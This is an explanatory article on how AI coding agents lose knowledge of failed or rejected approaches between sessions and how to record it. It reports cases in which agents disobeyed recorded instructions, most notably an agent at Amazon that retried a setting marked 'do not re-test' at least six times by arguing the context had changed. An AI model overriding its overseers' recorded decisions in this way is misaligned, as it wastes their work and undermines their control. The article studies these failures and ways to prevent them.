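# Preserving Negative Knowledge About Rejected Approaches Across AI Agent Sessions

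## Why agents propose again what was already rejected

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM), a system trained to produce text, carry out a task by taking actions. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, receives the result, and chooses the next action. Most of the evidence on what agents forget comes from coding agents, which work inside a software project. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one run of such an agent as producing the software it wrote or changed, feedback such as test results, and a trajectory, which is the full log of the agent's actions and what it observed after each. The software stays in use, but many agents use the feedback to finish the current task and carry nothing into the next one.

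The knowledge lost between sessions is often negative knowledge, which covers what does not work or what somebody decided against, and why. A working solution stays in the code, where an agent can find it in the next session, but a failed attempt usually leaves the code unchanged. An agent that starts afresh may therefore propose the same idea again.

### What is left when a session ends

A session is one continuous run of an agent. During a session, the model works from its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the task, the instructions, the files the agent has opened, and the model's earlier replies. Using an agent does not retrain the model, so anything that was only in the context window is lost when the session ends.

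*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a minimal example of this mechanism in Ark, a small research prototype. Ark keeps a list that records each step's number, the tool the agent ran and the output. It builds each new LLM request from that list, which stops the agent from repeating an action it has already taken. But the list is held only in memory and disappears when the program exits, so the next run starts with an empty list and can repeat the same actions. Saving the list to disk and loading it again would give the next run a record of what the agent had already tried.

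Commercial agents do save some information between sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window and loads instruction files and notes into it. People write the instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which sit in the code repository. The agent writes the notes, which form a memory store, meaning any saved text or database that later sessions can read. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index load at the start, whichever limit comes first, and the agent opens the detailed notes if it decides it needs them. The agent leaves out of its notes anything it could work out from the code, including debugging fixes. That makes sense for a fix that worked, but the agent can't work out a failed fix from code that doesn't contain it. The notes do have a category for decisions that the code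 and its history do not reveal, but the agent judges what is worth keeping. Claude Code also stores the trajectories and deletes them after a set period.

An agent can lose information before a session ends. Recent Claude models have context windows of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), but a long session can still fill one. Claude Code then performs compaction, replacing older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. According to Anthropic, most of the startup material reloads from disk afterwards, but anything people said only in conversation, including rules, is kept only if the summary includes it. In *Context Anchoring* (2026), Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that the model loses the reasons for a decision before it loses the decision itself. In his example, the model still has the team's choice of one database system, PostgreSQL, over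 another, MongoDB, but has lost the reasons for it and suggests designs that suit MongoDB. This is one practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but it fits how summaries work, since reasons take more words than conclusions.

### A queue that moved to Redis and back

Suppose a company's web application has a job queue, a list of tasks to run later, such as sending receipts. The application stores the queue in PostgreSQL, which writes its data to disk. In one session, an agent moves the queue to Redis, a faster data store that works in main memory. Redis can keep a copy on disk, but the company's hosting plan does not support this, so the waiting jobs disappear at every restart and the team reverts the change.

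Some weeks later, someone asks the agent in a new session to speed up the queue. The agent reads the code, finds a queue in PostgreSQL, and proposes Redis. This is sensible given what it can see, since many teams run their queues on Redis. Four months after the revert, the company moves to a hosting plan that, unlike the old one, keeps a copy of Redis data on disk. Redis might now be the right choice, and a note forbidding it would do harm.

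### What the code leaves out

After the revert, the files are the same as before the move. The history in git, which stores successive versions of the code, contains two commits (saved changes), one that adds Redis and one that removes it. Git's default revert message identifies the commit being undone but doesn't include a reason. If the team had tried Redis on a separate branch and deleted the branch, the repository might contain no trace of the attempt.

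*Lore* (2026), a proposal for richer commit messages, calls the missing part the "Decision Shadow". A commit keeps the final change but not the alternatives, the reasons against them or the known weaknesses. In an example from Garg that is close to the job queue, a program that uses BullMQ, a job queue library, without a wrapper looks the same whether the team debated a wrapper and rejected it or nobody questioned the first draft.

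One study has counts that support these arguments from experience. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) looked for the reasons behind code changes in several kinds of text. It found some rationale in 61 of 63 commit messages, 42 of 49 pull requests (changes submitted for review) and 18 of 24 issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks). But the commit messages mostly stated goals, and none mentioned alternatives, which appeared only in issues, pull requests and code reviews. The sample is small, but the pattern is clear enough to matter for agents, because an agent that reads the code and the commit log thoroughly can still miss every option the developers passed over.

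Conversations contain more of the alternatives, but the record is often incomplete. *Rationale in Development Chat Messages* (2017) found proposed alternatives for 79 percent of the issues that developers raised in chat. For 48 percent of those issues, the chat also contained the decision, and for 48 percent of the decisions it contained an argument in favour. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one issue in five had the alternatives, the decision and an argument for it in the chat. Developers may have settled some of the others face to face; one suggested leaving a question for the meeting. When developers work with an agent, much of this conversation takes place inside a session and is lost with it.

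In *PROJECTMEM*, Malo and Qiu (2026) logged six months of their own development work with coding agents across 27 projects. Of the 427 issues that ended in a recorded fix, 86 (one in five) had at least one recorded failed attempt first. The true share could be higher, because the log misses any attempt that an agent or script didn't record. The figure covers only failures, and it counts issues where a later session could repeat one. Malo and Qiu did not measure how many sessions did.

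### Four ways a record can fail

Writing the reason down is the obvious remedy. It can break at four points, and the job queue has room for all of them.

The record was never written. The team reverts the move to Redis, everyone present knows why, and nobody makes a note of it.

An agent can propose a rejected approach again because the record of the rejection never reaches it. The explanation may be in a closed pull request, or in the part of the notes index below the lines that load when a session starts. An agent asked to "speed up the queue" has no reason to open either.

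A record can reach the agent but be too broad or out of date. Suppose a team learned that its Redis queue loses jobs on a hosting plan that keeps no copy on disk, and recorded this as "Do not use Redis." That record is too broad because the failure has no bearing on using Redis as a cache, which holds temporary copies that the program can rebuild after a restart. A record's scope is the range of tasks and conditions to which it applies. Even a record with the right scope goes out of date if the hosting plan changes, because the record remains after its reason no longer holds.

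An agent can also read the record and not follow it. For example, it may propose Redis even though a correct, current note rejecting Redis is in its context window, perhaps arguing that this time is different. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that instruction files guide the model but don't guarantee strict compliance.

Fixing one of these causes can make another worse. Teams that record every failed attempt end up with long files, and Anthropic advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less well. A blunt "never use Redis" may be harder for an agent to explain away than a careful note with conditions, but it is also more likely to stay in place after the reason for it no longer applies.

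### Documented repeats

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, treats repetition of known mistakes as the core failure of coding agents without lasting memory. It bases this on a single case, *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026). Vasilopoulos, a chemist by training, used Claude Code to build a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation in 283 sessions over 70 days. His study starts from the premise that sessions begin unaware of past mistakes. It does not count how often mistakes were repeated or specify the model versions used.

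Vasilopoulos's case histories are more informative than the general claim. Agents building the in-game shop sent every network message by a fast method that does not guarantee delivery. Some messages to open or close the shop got lost, so players saw a shop window that should have closed. Sending everything by the guaranteed method fixed this but flooded the connection with 60 cursor positions a second. After several rounds of manual correction, a 126-line document recorded which method each kind of message needs. Message delivery for the next feature of the same type, a selection dial, worked on the first attempt. Vasilopoulos does not claim that the document caused this, and he had gained experience in the meantime. Records in the same project also went stale. At least twice, an outdated document led agents to write code that clashed with recent changes, in one case by connecting damage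 calculations to data fields that the project had already replaced.

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents proposed research questions and a principal investigator judged them, rejecting 75 in about 30 hours and accepting none from the first 17 batches. A few families of rejected ideas kept coming back and made up 52 of the 56 fresh proposals to that point. A manager agent then listed those families as excluded in the proposers' instructions, and the next nine proposals explored seven directions that had not appeared before. The sample is small, but the abrupt change suggests that the proposers had been repeating themselves because they had no such list. However, a ban on every rejected idea would have excluded one that the principal investigator later picked as the best starting point, and a reworked version of that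 idea passed.

A written record appears to have helped in both of these projects, but one at Amazon did not. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of running agents on two book recommendation systems. The agent changes how a model trains, runs the training, and keeps the change if the results improve. On one of the systems, training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) led to overfitting, meaning that the model fitted its training data too closely to do well on other data. A person recorded this in the agent's file of instructions and findings, with the words "do not re-test". The agent still tried 100 epochs at least six times across several runs. According to the paper, it rationalised each repeat by arguing that the context had changed. The argument had some basis, because the note gave a cause but no conditions, and the model's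 architecture did change over the twelve weeks. But the model overfitted each time, so the broad prohibition was right in this case.

The paper's description of that system names no model. The other system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write training scripts and Claude Opus 4.6 to check them. It spent roughly five iterations, of nine to nineteen hours each, on configurations already recorded as failures. The Sonnet agent also put the same prohibited file operation back into its script six times within four iterations. That repetition may have a different cause, because the reviewing agent in use at the time had returned malformed messages on 14 calls in a row, and some of its warnings may never have arrived. The team gave up on describing faults to the script-writing agent and had the checking agent rewrite the script instead.

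Models have improved since, and at least one failure of this kind may be becoming less common. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) draws on a ledger of 118 agent failures in a personal repository, nearly all from six weeks in September and October 2026. Failures of the same kind recurred after a fix in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in 8; the other 71 were too recent or too poorly documented to judge. The ledger covers all kinds of errors, most often stale documentation, so the 39 cases are not a count of repeated proposals. In one entry similar to the job queue case, an agent quoted an architectural decision from a log although a newer entry had reversed it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the repository to its state before the fix and gave the task to Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the corrective rule and three times without. In all six runs,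 the agent read the newest entry first and answered correctly. Three runs per condition are too few to establish that the failure is gone, and the original incidents involved other models. The test was also fairly easy because the reversal was in the same log as the old decision.

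## Failed attempts, rejected options and prohibitions

The Amazon note about 100 epochs combined a result (the model overfitted) with an order ("do not re-test"). The agent answered both by arguing that the context had changed. Changed conditions are a fair reason to doubt that an old result still applies, but they do not cancel an order. Negative knowledge includes both results and orders, but the older literature rarely separates them.

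### Where the idea comes from

In *Negative Expertise* (1994), Marvin Minsky argued, without offering experiments, that much of what experts know is what not to do. He was criticising expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "IF X happens, DO Y" but had few rules like "IF you are close to a precipice, DON'T walk toward it." He thought researchers had overlooked this negative knowledge because it "never appears in behavior." Someone watching an expert sees only the steps the expert takes. Minsky also thought that negative knowledge speeds up the search for solutions by keeping some options from coming to mind. For example, a person leaving a room doesn't have to reject the window, because the idea of using it never comes up.

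Education researchers later applied the idea to learning from errors. In a 2005 book, Fritz Oser and Maria Spychiger defined negative knowledge as knowledge of what something is not, how it does not work, which strategies fail to solve a problem, and why. *Negative Knowledge* (Gartmeier, Bauer and colleagues, 2008), which translates that definition from German, restricts the term to what people learn from experience about what is wrong and what to avoid in a given work situation. Its example is a New York taxi driver who knows that Broadway, the shortest route for a certain trip, is slow because of roadworks. The paper expresses this knowledge as "Do not drive via Broadway!" The driver's reason no longer holds once the roadworks end, but the command has no such limit, and neither does an instruction such as "Do not use Redis."

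A factual claim can also be worded as an instruction. Gartmeier and colleagues retell a story from Oser and Spychiger about a doctor in a Nepalese hospital who greets visiting physicians with a list of easy ways to kill a newborn. One entry, "Do not wash your hands prior to examining infants", is a claim about what causes deaths, so wording alone does not show whether a sentence is a fact or an order.

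The term "negative knowledge" has two other meanings that could be confused with this one. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina used it for "knowledge of the limits of knowing", such as particle physicists' detailed study of the errors in their own detectors. Parviainen and Eriksson (2006), in *Negative knowledge, expertise and organisations*, used it for the ability to set aside what one knows when a new situation does not fit it. Neither is knowledge of failed approaches, but Knorr Cetina observed a practice that is a good model for recording them. Her earlier paper, *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, describes physicists who looked for a particle called the top quark and did not find it, but could still report that it was unlikely to exist below a certain mass. Because they stated that limit, their result remained correct when other physicists found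 the top quark at a higher mass in 1995.

Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, considered what happens when a field leaves its failures unpublished. When no effect exists, about 5 percent of studies will still find one by chance at the usual statistical threshold. In the extreme case, journals publish only those studies, and the other 95 percent stay in file drawers. Rosenthal calculated how many unpublished null results would be enough to remove the support for a published finding.

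He worried that readers would believe false findings. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, is more concerned with wasted work. Scientists get little credit for writing up failures, so failures often go unreported and colleagues elsewhere repeat them. An AI agent needs no credit, so a team can assign one to write up failures, and the project will then waste effort on a failed route only once. Wang defines negative knowledge broadly, including abandoned experiments and rejected interpretations as well as methods that did not work.

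### Three records of the same decision

A failure report is a factual claim of the form "approach A, for goal G, under conditions C, gave result E on date t". For the job queue, it could read:

> We moved the job queue to Redis (A) to make it faster (G). On our hosting plan, which keeps no copy of Redis data on disk (C), all waiting jobs disappeared at every restart (E). This happened on 3 March 2026 (t).

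If somebody repeats the move on the same plan and no jobs disappear, the report was wrong or left out a condition that mattered. If the company changes its hosting plan, the report still describes what happened on the old plan but does not cover the new one. Only a new run or good documentation of the new plan can show how Redis would behave there.

A rejected option is an approach that lost a comparison under stated criteria:

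> We compared PostgreSQL and Redis for the job queue and kept PostgreSQL. Our criteria, in order, were no lost jobs, few systems to maintain, and speed. Redis is faster, but it loses jobs on our hosting plan and would be one more system to maintain. 4 March 2026.

The new hosting plan removes one objection to Redis, so the team has a reason to compare it with PostgreSQL again. The team may still choose PostgreSQL, because it wants to maintain fewer systems even if Redis passes its test. The decision can also stop holding without any change to Redis, if the team puts speed ahead of maintenance once the queue grows or if a new alternative beats both.

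A prohibition is an instruction not to do something, issued by someone entitled to give it:

> Do not move the job queue out of PostgreSQL. Head of operations, 5 March 2026.

A prohibition is an instruction, not a claim, so evidence cannot make it true or false. Evidence can show that it is pointless or even harmful, and an agent with such evidence should take it to the head of operations. But the prohibition stands until the head of operations or someone else with the authority withdraws it, even if the reason for it was mistaken from the start. The issuer can also set an end in advance, such as "until we change hosting plans". The record needs the issuer's name or role and a date so that others can check the factual claim that someone issued the prohibition.

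An agent that treats the failure report as a prohibition will not try Redis on the new plan, where it might work well. An agent that treats the prohibition as a failure report may test Redis, find that no jobs disappear, and move the queue against orders.

Records that agents write for themselves are especially easy to misread. *Persistent Cross-Attempt State Optimization for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly tries to generate a whole code repository. After a weak attempt, it stores what went wrong, along with constraints for later attempts. Although these constraints look like prohibitions, they come from failures rather than from a person, so an agent should be free to drop one when the failure behind it no longer applies. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of LLM systems that look for security holes by trying to break in, similarly recommends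 not repeating a failed action "unless new evidence justifies revisiting" it. An agent can apply that rule only if it can tell its own conclusions from a person's orders, and that difference is easily lost when an agent summarises its notes.

*Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) suggests that phrasing every failure as an order adds little to reporting it. It examined language models that repeatedly pick candidates from a catalogue and sometimes propose one that has already failed the selection. An explicit "DO-NOT" sentence reduced these repeats substantially, but stating that the candidate's status was "rejected" achieved most of that reduction. If this carries over to coding agents, an accurate report gives most of the protection of an order without falsely presenting the failure as a prohibition.

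### Hard cases

A run that times out shows little about the approach itself. In one of Wang's tests, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three versions of a U-Net, a type of neural network, and each ran out of time on an ordinary processor. A separate agent read the logs, identified slow computation as the common cause, and recommended linear regression, a much simpler method, which then passed. The failure report should state the time limit and the hardware, and claim only that these three versions did not finish under those conditions. Claiming that U-Nets do not work for this task would go too far, because no version produced a result and a U-Net might do better on a faster machine.

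A bug can make a sound method fail. If the code for the Redis queue deleted each job before running it, a crash halfway through would lose the job for good, but the fault would be in the code, not in Redis. Wang's records have a field that separates implementation failures from method failures, but it helps only if somebody has found the bug. Otherwise the writer should identify the version of the code and leave the cause open, because the claim "Redis loses jobs" will stay in the records after the bug is fixed.

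An option that the team dropped because of its licence fee, without trying it, is a rejected option rather than a failed attempt. The record should include the fee and the budget at the time, because a lower fee or a larger budget would reopen the choice. If the finance department has barred all paid licences, the option is prohibited, and a lower fee does not change that.

A design that a user simply dislikes is a rejected option. The user's taste is the only criterion, so no benchmark result can overturn the rejection, but the user can reverse it at any time without giving a reason. An agent that stores "I don't like the dark sidebar" as "dark sidebars forbidden" has invented a prohibition, because the user has not yet told it never to propose one. If the difference matters, the agent can ask what the user meant, and until then the safest record is the user's own words.

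An idea rejected without a trial has no result E, so it cannot be a failure report, however certain everyone was that it would fail. The research questions that the principal investigator turned down in the quantum-spin project are an example. Such ideas belong among the rejected options, with the prediction marked as a prediction. A later session should be much more willing to test Redis after reading "We expected Redis to lose jobs" than after reading "Redis lost jobs".

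### Whether failures need records at all

The argument for giving failures their own records has three premises: failures take a lot of effort to find, the finished work does not show them, and somebody is likely to try the same thing again. Each premise is true of only some failures.

The time it takes to discover a failure varies widely. A misspelled command fails within a second, while one iteration on Amazon's second system took nine to nineteen hours. Wang's figures allow a rough comparison between recording a failure and trying again. On tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a set of programming problems taken from published research, a first attempt, a record of its failure and a second attempt together used about 53,000 tokens. Writing the record took about 19,000 of these, slightly more than the roughly 17,000 left for each attempt. Reading the record took only about 300 tokens.

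Let w be the resources needed to write a record, r the resources needed to read it, and c the resources used by repeating the failure. Suppose n later sessions read the record, and each would otherwise have repeated the failure with probability p. If agents always heed the record, it saves more than it uses when n(pc − r) > w. With Wang's numbers, this takes three later sessions if the chance of a repeat is one in two, and 14 if it is one in ten. For a nineteen-hour run, preventing one repeat would be enough. Wang used a separate agent to study the logs and write each record. A short note by the agent that has just seen the failure should take far fewer resources, though that agent may also be a worse judge of what went wrong.

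The best-supported premise is that failures are invisible in the finished work. Minsky made this point about experts, and a reverted change to a program is a good example. People also do not readily supply the missing knowledge when asked. When Gartmeier and colleagues prepared a study of nurses who care for the elderly, they found in informal interviews that the question "What should be avoided?" was hard to answer. It became easier once people had thought about what the patient's condition demanded. This is a reason to record a failure when it happens rather than ask about it months later. Some failures do leave a trace, however. If the team adds an automated test that restarts the queue and checks that no jobs are missing, the test will catch the same mistake again, and a written record mainly adds the explanation.

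Agents are more likely to retry a failed approach if it looks sensible. A new session may well propose Redis again, but few will repeat an eccentric idea. *From Assistant to Agent* found that agents repeated mistakes both within a run and across separate runs of the same task. In Wang's brain-signal task, the agent kept using U-Nets for three rounds even though it could see its earlier code and errors.

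A record can fail to help even when all three premises are true. Wang tested whether records help, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 tasks. The agent solved 12 on its first attempt and also 12 on a fresh attempt with no memory. With one record of the earlier failure, it solved 14. Three rounds of attempts with the raw code and error output brought the total to 17, and a further attempt with a record distilled from three failed rounds brought it to 18. The written records added only one or two tasks, so the gains could be chance.

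In a second experiment, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on three wave-simulation problems. They solved none without records, one with records of successes only, and all three with records of failures only. The advantage of failure records is striking, but it rests on only three problems. Those records also contained advice on what to do instead, including settings that worked, so the knowledge that helped was partly positive.

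Some evidence suggests that a record can also do harm. *Visible but Not Avoided* cites an experiment in which a record of a failed tool call made very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) more likely to repeat the call. Most of the effect came from the wording of the call, which suggests that the models were copying text from their context. Telling them not to repeat the call made no difference. Such an instruction did help in the paper's own tests, so the effect may not extend to the models that people use for coding.

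A more serious objection is that a strong model can work out a failure again so easily that nobody needs to record it. The molecular biologists Knorr Cetina studied had a similar attitude and seldom investigated why a procedure went wrong. They tried variations until one worked, and she thought this no less effective than the physicists' careful study of errors. An agent that can run a full set of tests in a minute can work the same way. A capable model may not even need to run anything. If asked to speed up the queue, it might look up the hosting plan before proposing Redis and see that the plan keeps no copy on disk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed no corrective rule in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test.

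The objection therefore holds for many failure reports, where the agent can find the cause in documents it can read or with a quick, harmless test. It does not hold where the failure shows up only after many hours or in front of customers, or where nobody can recreate the original conditions. As models improve, more failures will become easy to rediscover, and a team that needs to shorten its notes can start by removing those.

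The objection is partly right about rejected options. A strong model can repeat the comparison between PostgreSQL and Redis, and may do it better than the team did. But it needs the team's criteria, and nothing in the code shows that the team cares more about having few systems than about speed. If the team writes down those priorities where the agent will read them, the record of each comparison matters less.

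The objection fails for prohibitions. An agent may correctly infer that moving the queue would be unwise, but it can't infer from the code that the head of operations has forbidden the move. Trial and error can't replace the record, because an agent that learns of the prohibition by moving the queue has already broken it.

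## How far one failure generalises

A failure happens under one set of conditions, and later attempts never match those conditions exactly. Whoever records the failure has to decide which differences matter. The team that lost its queued jobs could write that Redis fails as a job queue on the team's current hosting plan, that it fails as a job queue anywhere, or that Redis fails at everything. Broader wording prevents more repeated failures, but it also rules out more approaches that would work.

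Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1970s, in programs that solve puzzles by guessing. They found an exact answer for cases where the program knows why a guess failed.

### Recording the combination that failed

In 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman of MIT published a method they had built into a program for analysing electrical circuits. The program makes assumptions, for example that a certain transistor is switched on, and works out the consequences until two of them contradict each other. It then traces the contradiction back to the assumptions that produced it, whereas a simpler program would take back its most recent assumption, even if that assumption had nothing to do with the contradiction. In *Interview with Richard Stallman* (Andrews, 2005), Stallman says the program records that combination of assumptions and never again tries a set that includes it. He adds that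 people had long reasoned this way before computers did.

A nogood is a set of assumptions that cannot all hold. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) put the bookkeeping in a separate component that other programs could use. It stores the reasons for each statement, so a statement can lose its support when one of its reasons is withdrawn. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) also labels every statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows.

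One of de Kleer's examples has three unknowns, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. x cannot equal y, y cannot equal z, and each value requires a slow calculation to check. A program that starts with all three at 0 finds that y and z clash, which gives the nogood {y = 0, z = 0}. Because x played no part in the clash, the program can also skip that pair when x is 1, although it has never tried that combination. Testing every combination takes 24 slow calculations, and ordinary backtracking takes 14. Keeping track of what each result depended on avoids eight of those 14.

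A program can generalise correctly from one failure by leaving out the assumptions that did not contribute to it. Any set that contains a nogood (a set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction) is also a nogood, so a shorter nogood rules out more combinations. De Kleer's system looks for the shortest valid version of each nogood. If it left out an assumption that did contribute, it would also rule out solutions.

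### The nogood for the job queue

The failure of the Redis queue depended on four assumptions:

- Q: the job queue runs in Redis.
- N: the hosting plan keeps no copy of Redis data on disk.
- S: Redis restarts while jobs are waiting.
- L: no job may be lost.

If Q is true, the waiting jobs are in Redis, which holds them in main memory. A restart (S) empties that memory, and because of N there is no copy to reload. The jobs are lost, which contradicts L. The nogood is {Q, N, S, L}, or written as a formula:

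> not (Q and N and S and L)

All four assumptions are necessary. If Redis keeps a copy of the jobs on disk, it can reload them. If Redis never restarts, its memory stays intact. If the jobs only make thumbnail images that the application can request again, the team may accept losing a few. If the queue stays in PostgreSQL, a Redis restart does not affect it.

The failure justifies banning the Redis queue only while N, S and L all hold. The rule "Never run the queue in Redis" drops those three premises and leaves the nogood {Q}. Four assumptions that can each be true or false allow 16 combinations. The full nogood, {Q, N, S, L}, excludes one of them, while {Q} excludes eight. The failure gives no grounds for excluding the other seven.

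"Never use Redis" is broader still, because it forbids U, "the application uses Redis for something". Q implies U, but U can be true when Q is false, as when the application uses Redis only to cache web pages. The short ban forbids that cache, although a restart would only make a few pages load slowly.

De Kleer criticised earlier truth maintenance systems for similarly ruling out too much. When two assumptions contradicted each other, those systems worked with one and set the other aside. But the contradiction rules out only conclusions that need both, and each assumption may still be worth exploring separately. An agent that rejects Redis for every purpose after the queue fails makes the same mistake.

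When the company changes its hosting plan, N becomes false. The nogood is still true, but it no longer rules out the Redis queue because the four assumptions are no longer all true. Nobody has to edit the record, but the agent does need to find out that N has changed. If the company later returns to the old plan, the ban applies again. A rule such as "Never use Redis" would apply under either plan because it contains no conditions.

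The end of the ban is not evidence that Redis will work, because a different nogood may apply on the new plan. For example, if the host copies the data to disk only every few minutes, a restart will still lose the jobs that arrived since the last copy.

To save space, De Kleer's system deletes a specific nogood when it finds a more general one that covers it. If the general nogood later has to be removed, the system must restore all the specific ones, which can take an enormous amount of work. A team that replaces several careful entries about Redis with "never use Redis" has the same problem when the ban proves too broad, and may have no copy of the old entries.

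### Failures with an unknown cause

A truth maintenance system can identify which assumptions produced a contradiction because it records every step of the derivation. An agent whose run fails usually has only the result and some logs. Any condition of the run could have contributed, including conditions nobody recorded. A record that lists them all won't overgeneralise the failure, but it may never match another attempt. To shorten the list, the agent needs either an explanation of the failure, such as one based on how Redis stores its data, or further runs that change one condition at a time.

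*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents this task in 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. The agents played each game several times and had to work out the rules from the results. Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max tested their ideas about the rules and revised them when a result did not fit. Weaker models sometimes changed several things at once, which made it hard to tell what had affected the result.

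Even with a strong model, the record of a failure can be too broad. In one game, the player combines ingredients to make gems. Opus 5 played it with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between rounds. After one combination failed, the new instructions told the agent to avoid many others, including one that would have succeeded.

This is one case from one run, and Li and colleagues do not count how often it happened. Even with such rules, EvoTest had the highest peak and average scores across all 20 games among the six methods they compared using Opus 5 in the same basic setup. Those scores reflect everything the agent learned, from successes as well as failures.

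### Bans that nobody tests

If a team wrongly believes that Redis is unsafe for its queue, it will not use Redis, so nothing will happen to correct the belief. A team that makes the opposite mistake will find out when it uses Redis and loses some jobs.

Learners who repeat what worked and avoid what failed collect little further evidence about the options they avoid. They become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

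The effect is large even for a fairly good approach. Suppose an approach succeeds 60 percent of the time, each use is independent of the others, and the team bans it at the first failure. The approach is still allowed after five uses only if all five succeed:

> 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

So in 92.2 percent of cases, the team has banned an approach that works more often than not. On average, the ban comes after two and a half uses. If the only alternative succeeds half the time, the team will usually settle on the worse option and never learn that it is worse.

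Waiting for a second failure before banning the approach raises its chance of surviving five uses from 7.8 to 33.7 percent, but the team also takes longer to drop bad approaches. An approach that succeeds only 20 percent of the time would get 2.5 uses on average instead of 1.25. Denrell and March describe the general trade-off, in which protecting good options from early rejection makes people persist longer with poor ones.

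They also find that the bias weakens when learners remember less reliably. An agent that forgets everything between sessions wastes time repeating failures, but it also gives every approach another chance. Adding a memory store reduces the repetition but introduces the hot stove effect. Softer wording may not remove the problem entirely, because Denrell extends the theory to learners who choose a disliked option less often rather than never.

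The calculation applies only when chance plays a part, such as when a network connection is unreliable or a training run depends on random starting values. On the old hosting plan, Redis loses the waiting jobs at every restart, so one failure with a known cause is enough to justify a ban. Repeated failures can also justify one when the cause is less clear. At Amazon, training for 100 epochs led to overfitting on each of at least six repeats. If the setting worked 60 percent of the time, the chance of six failures in a row would be 0.4 percent.

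### Lessons from bad luck

An agent can turn a chance failure into a rule even when it has good evidence against the rule. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or exporting data. Each task offered two tools and a log of their last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent.

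In the most relevant condition, an earlier run had used the better tool and hit a temporary error, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the earlier run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Both groups had a record of the failure, so the lesson itself caused the difference.

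One more failure should hardly have mattered against such a log. If a tool has succeeded in 255 of 300 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 85.0 to 84.7 percent. Nakayashiki also set up the tasks so that no single further result could stop the better tool from being clearly better.

Some of the models' caution was defensible, because a recent error can be a sign that a tool is currently broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent and that the next run had always started normally. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18.1 points in tasks without that statement. The effect also varied between models. It was clear for Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, but below 10 points for GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and the three Claude 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet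 and Opus).

Changing the instruction for writing lessons reduced the share of worse choices. The original instruction came from ReasoningBank, a memory system that uses one prompt after successes and another after failures. When Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the share fell to 7.5 percent. A single prompt for both outcomes, which also let the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1 percent. The tasks were artificial, and the models only named a tool without running it. Still, both changes are small, and teams that have agents write up their failures could easily allow "no lesson" as an answer.

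### When another attempt is worth it

A team can avoid both permanent bans and endless repeats by comparing what a retry would cost with what it might gain. Let q be the chance that the retry succeeds, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost of trying. A retry is worthwhile when

> qB > C

Suppose a faster queue would save the team 40 hours of work, and testing Redis on a separate server takes 3 hours. If the chance of success is 0.2, the expected gain is 0.2 × 40 − 3 = 5 hours, so the team should try again even though the test will probably fail. The break-even chance of success is 3/40 = 0.075, and below that the team should keep the ban.

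The estimated time for a retry should include repairing any damage a failure would do. If the team tested Redis on the live system and a failure meant another 20 hours of repairing customers' orders, the expected time would be 3 + 0.8 × 20 = 19 hours, which exceeds the expected benefit of 8 hours. The same retry is therefore sensible on a test server but too risky on the live system. Longer experiments also need a higher chance of success. With the same benefit of 40 hours, a 19-hour experiment needs a chance above 0.475.

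Estimating q is the hard part, and it is easier when the record includes the conditions under which the approach failed. A record that says only "Never use Redis" gives the agent no condition to check. With a fuller record, the agent might estimate a 25 percent chance that the new hosting plan keeps a copy on disk, and an 80 percent chance that Redis works if it does. If Redis cannot work without the copy, q is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Reading the plan's documentation takes minutes and would change q to either 0.8 or zero, so the agent should do that before running a three-hour test.

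Each failed retry should lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose a different approach failed for unknown reasons. There is a one-in-three chance that it is sound and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a two-in-three chance that it never works. The chance of success is again 0.2. If a retry fails, the chance that the approach is sound falls to one in six, and the chance of success falls to 0.1. With the same effort and benefits as before, another attempt is still worth an expected hour. If that fails too, the chance of success drops to about 0.044 and the team should stop.

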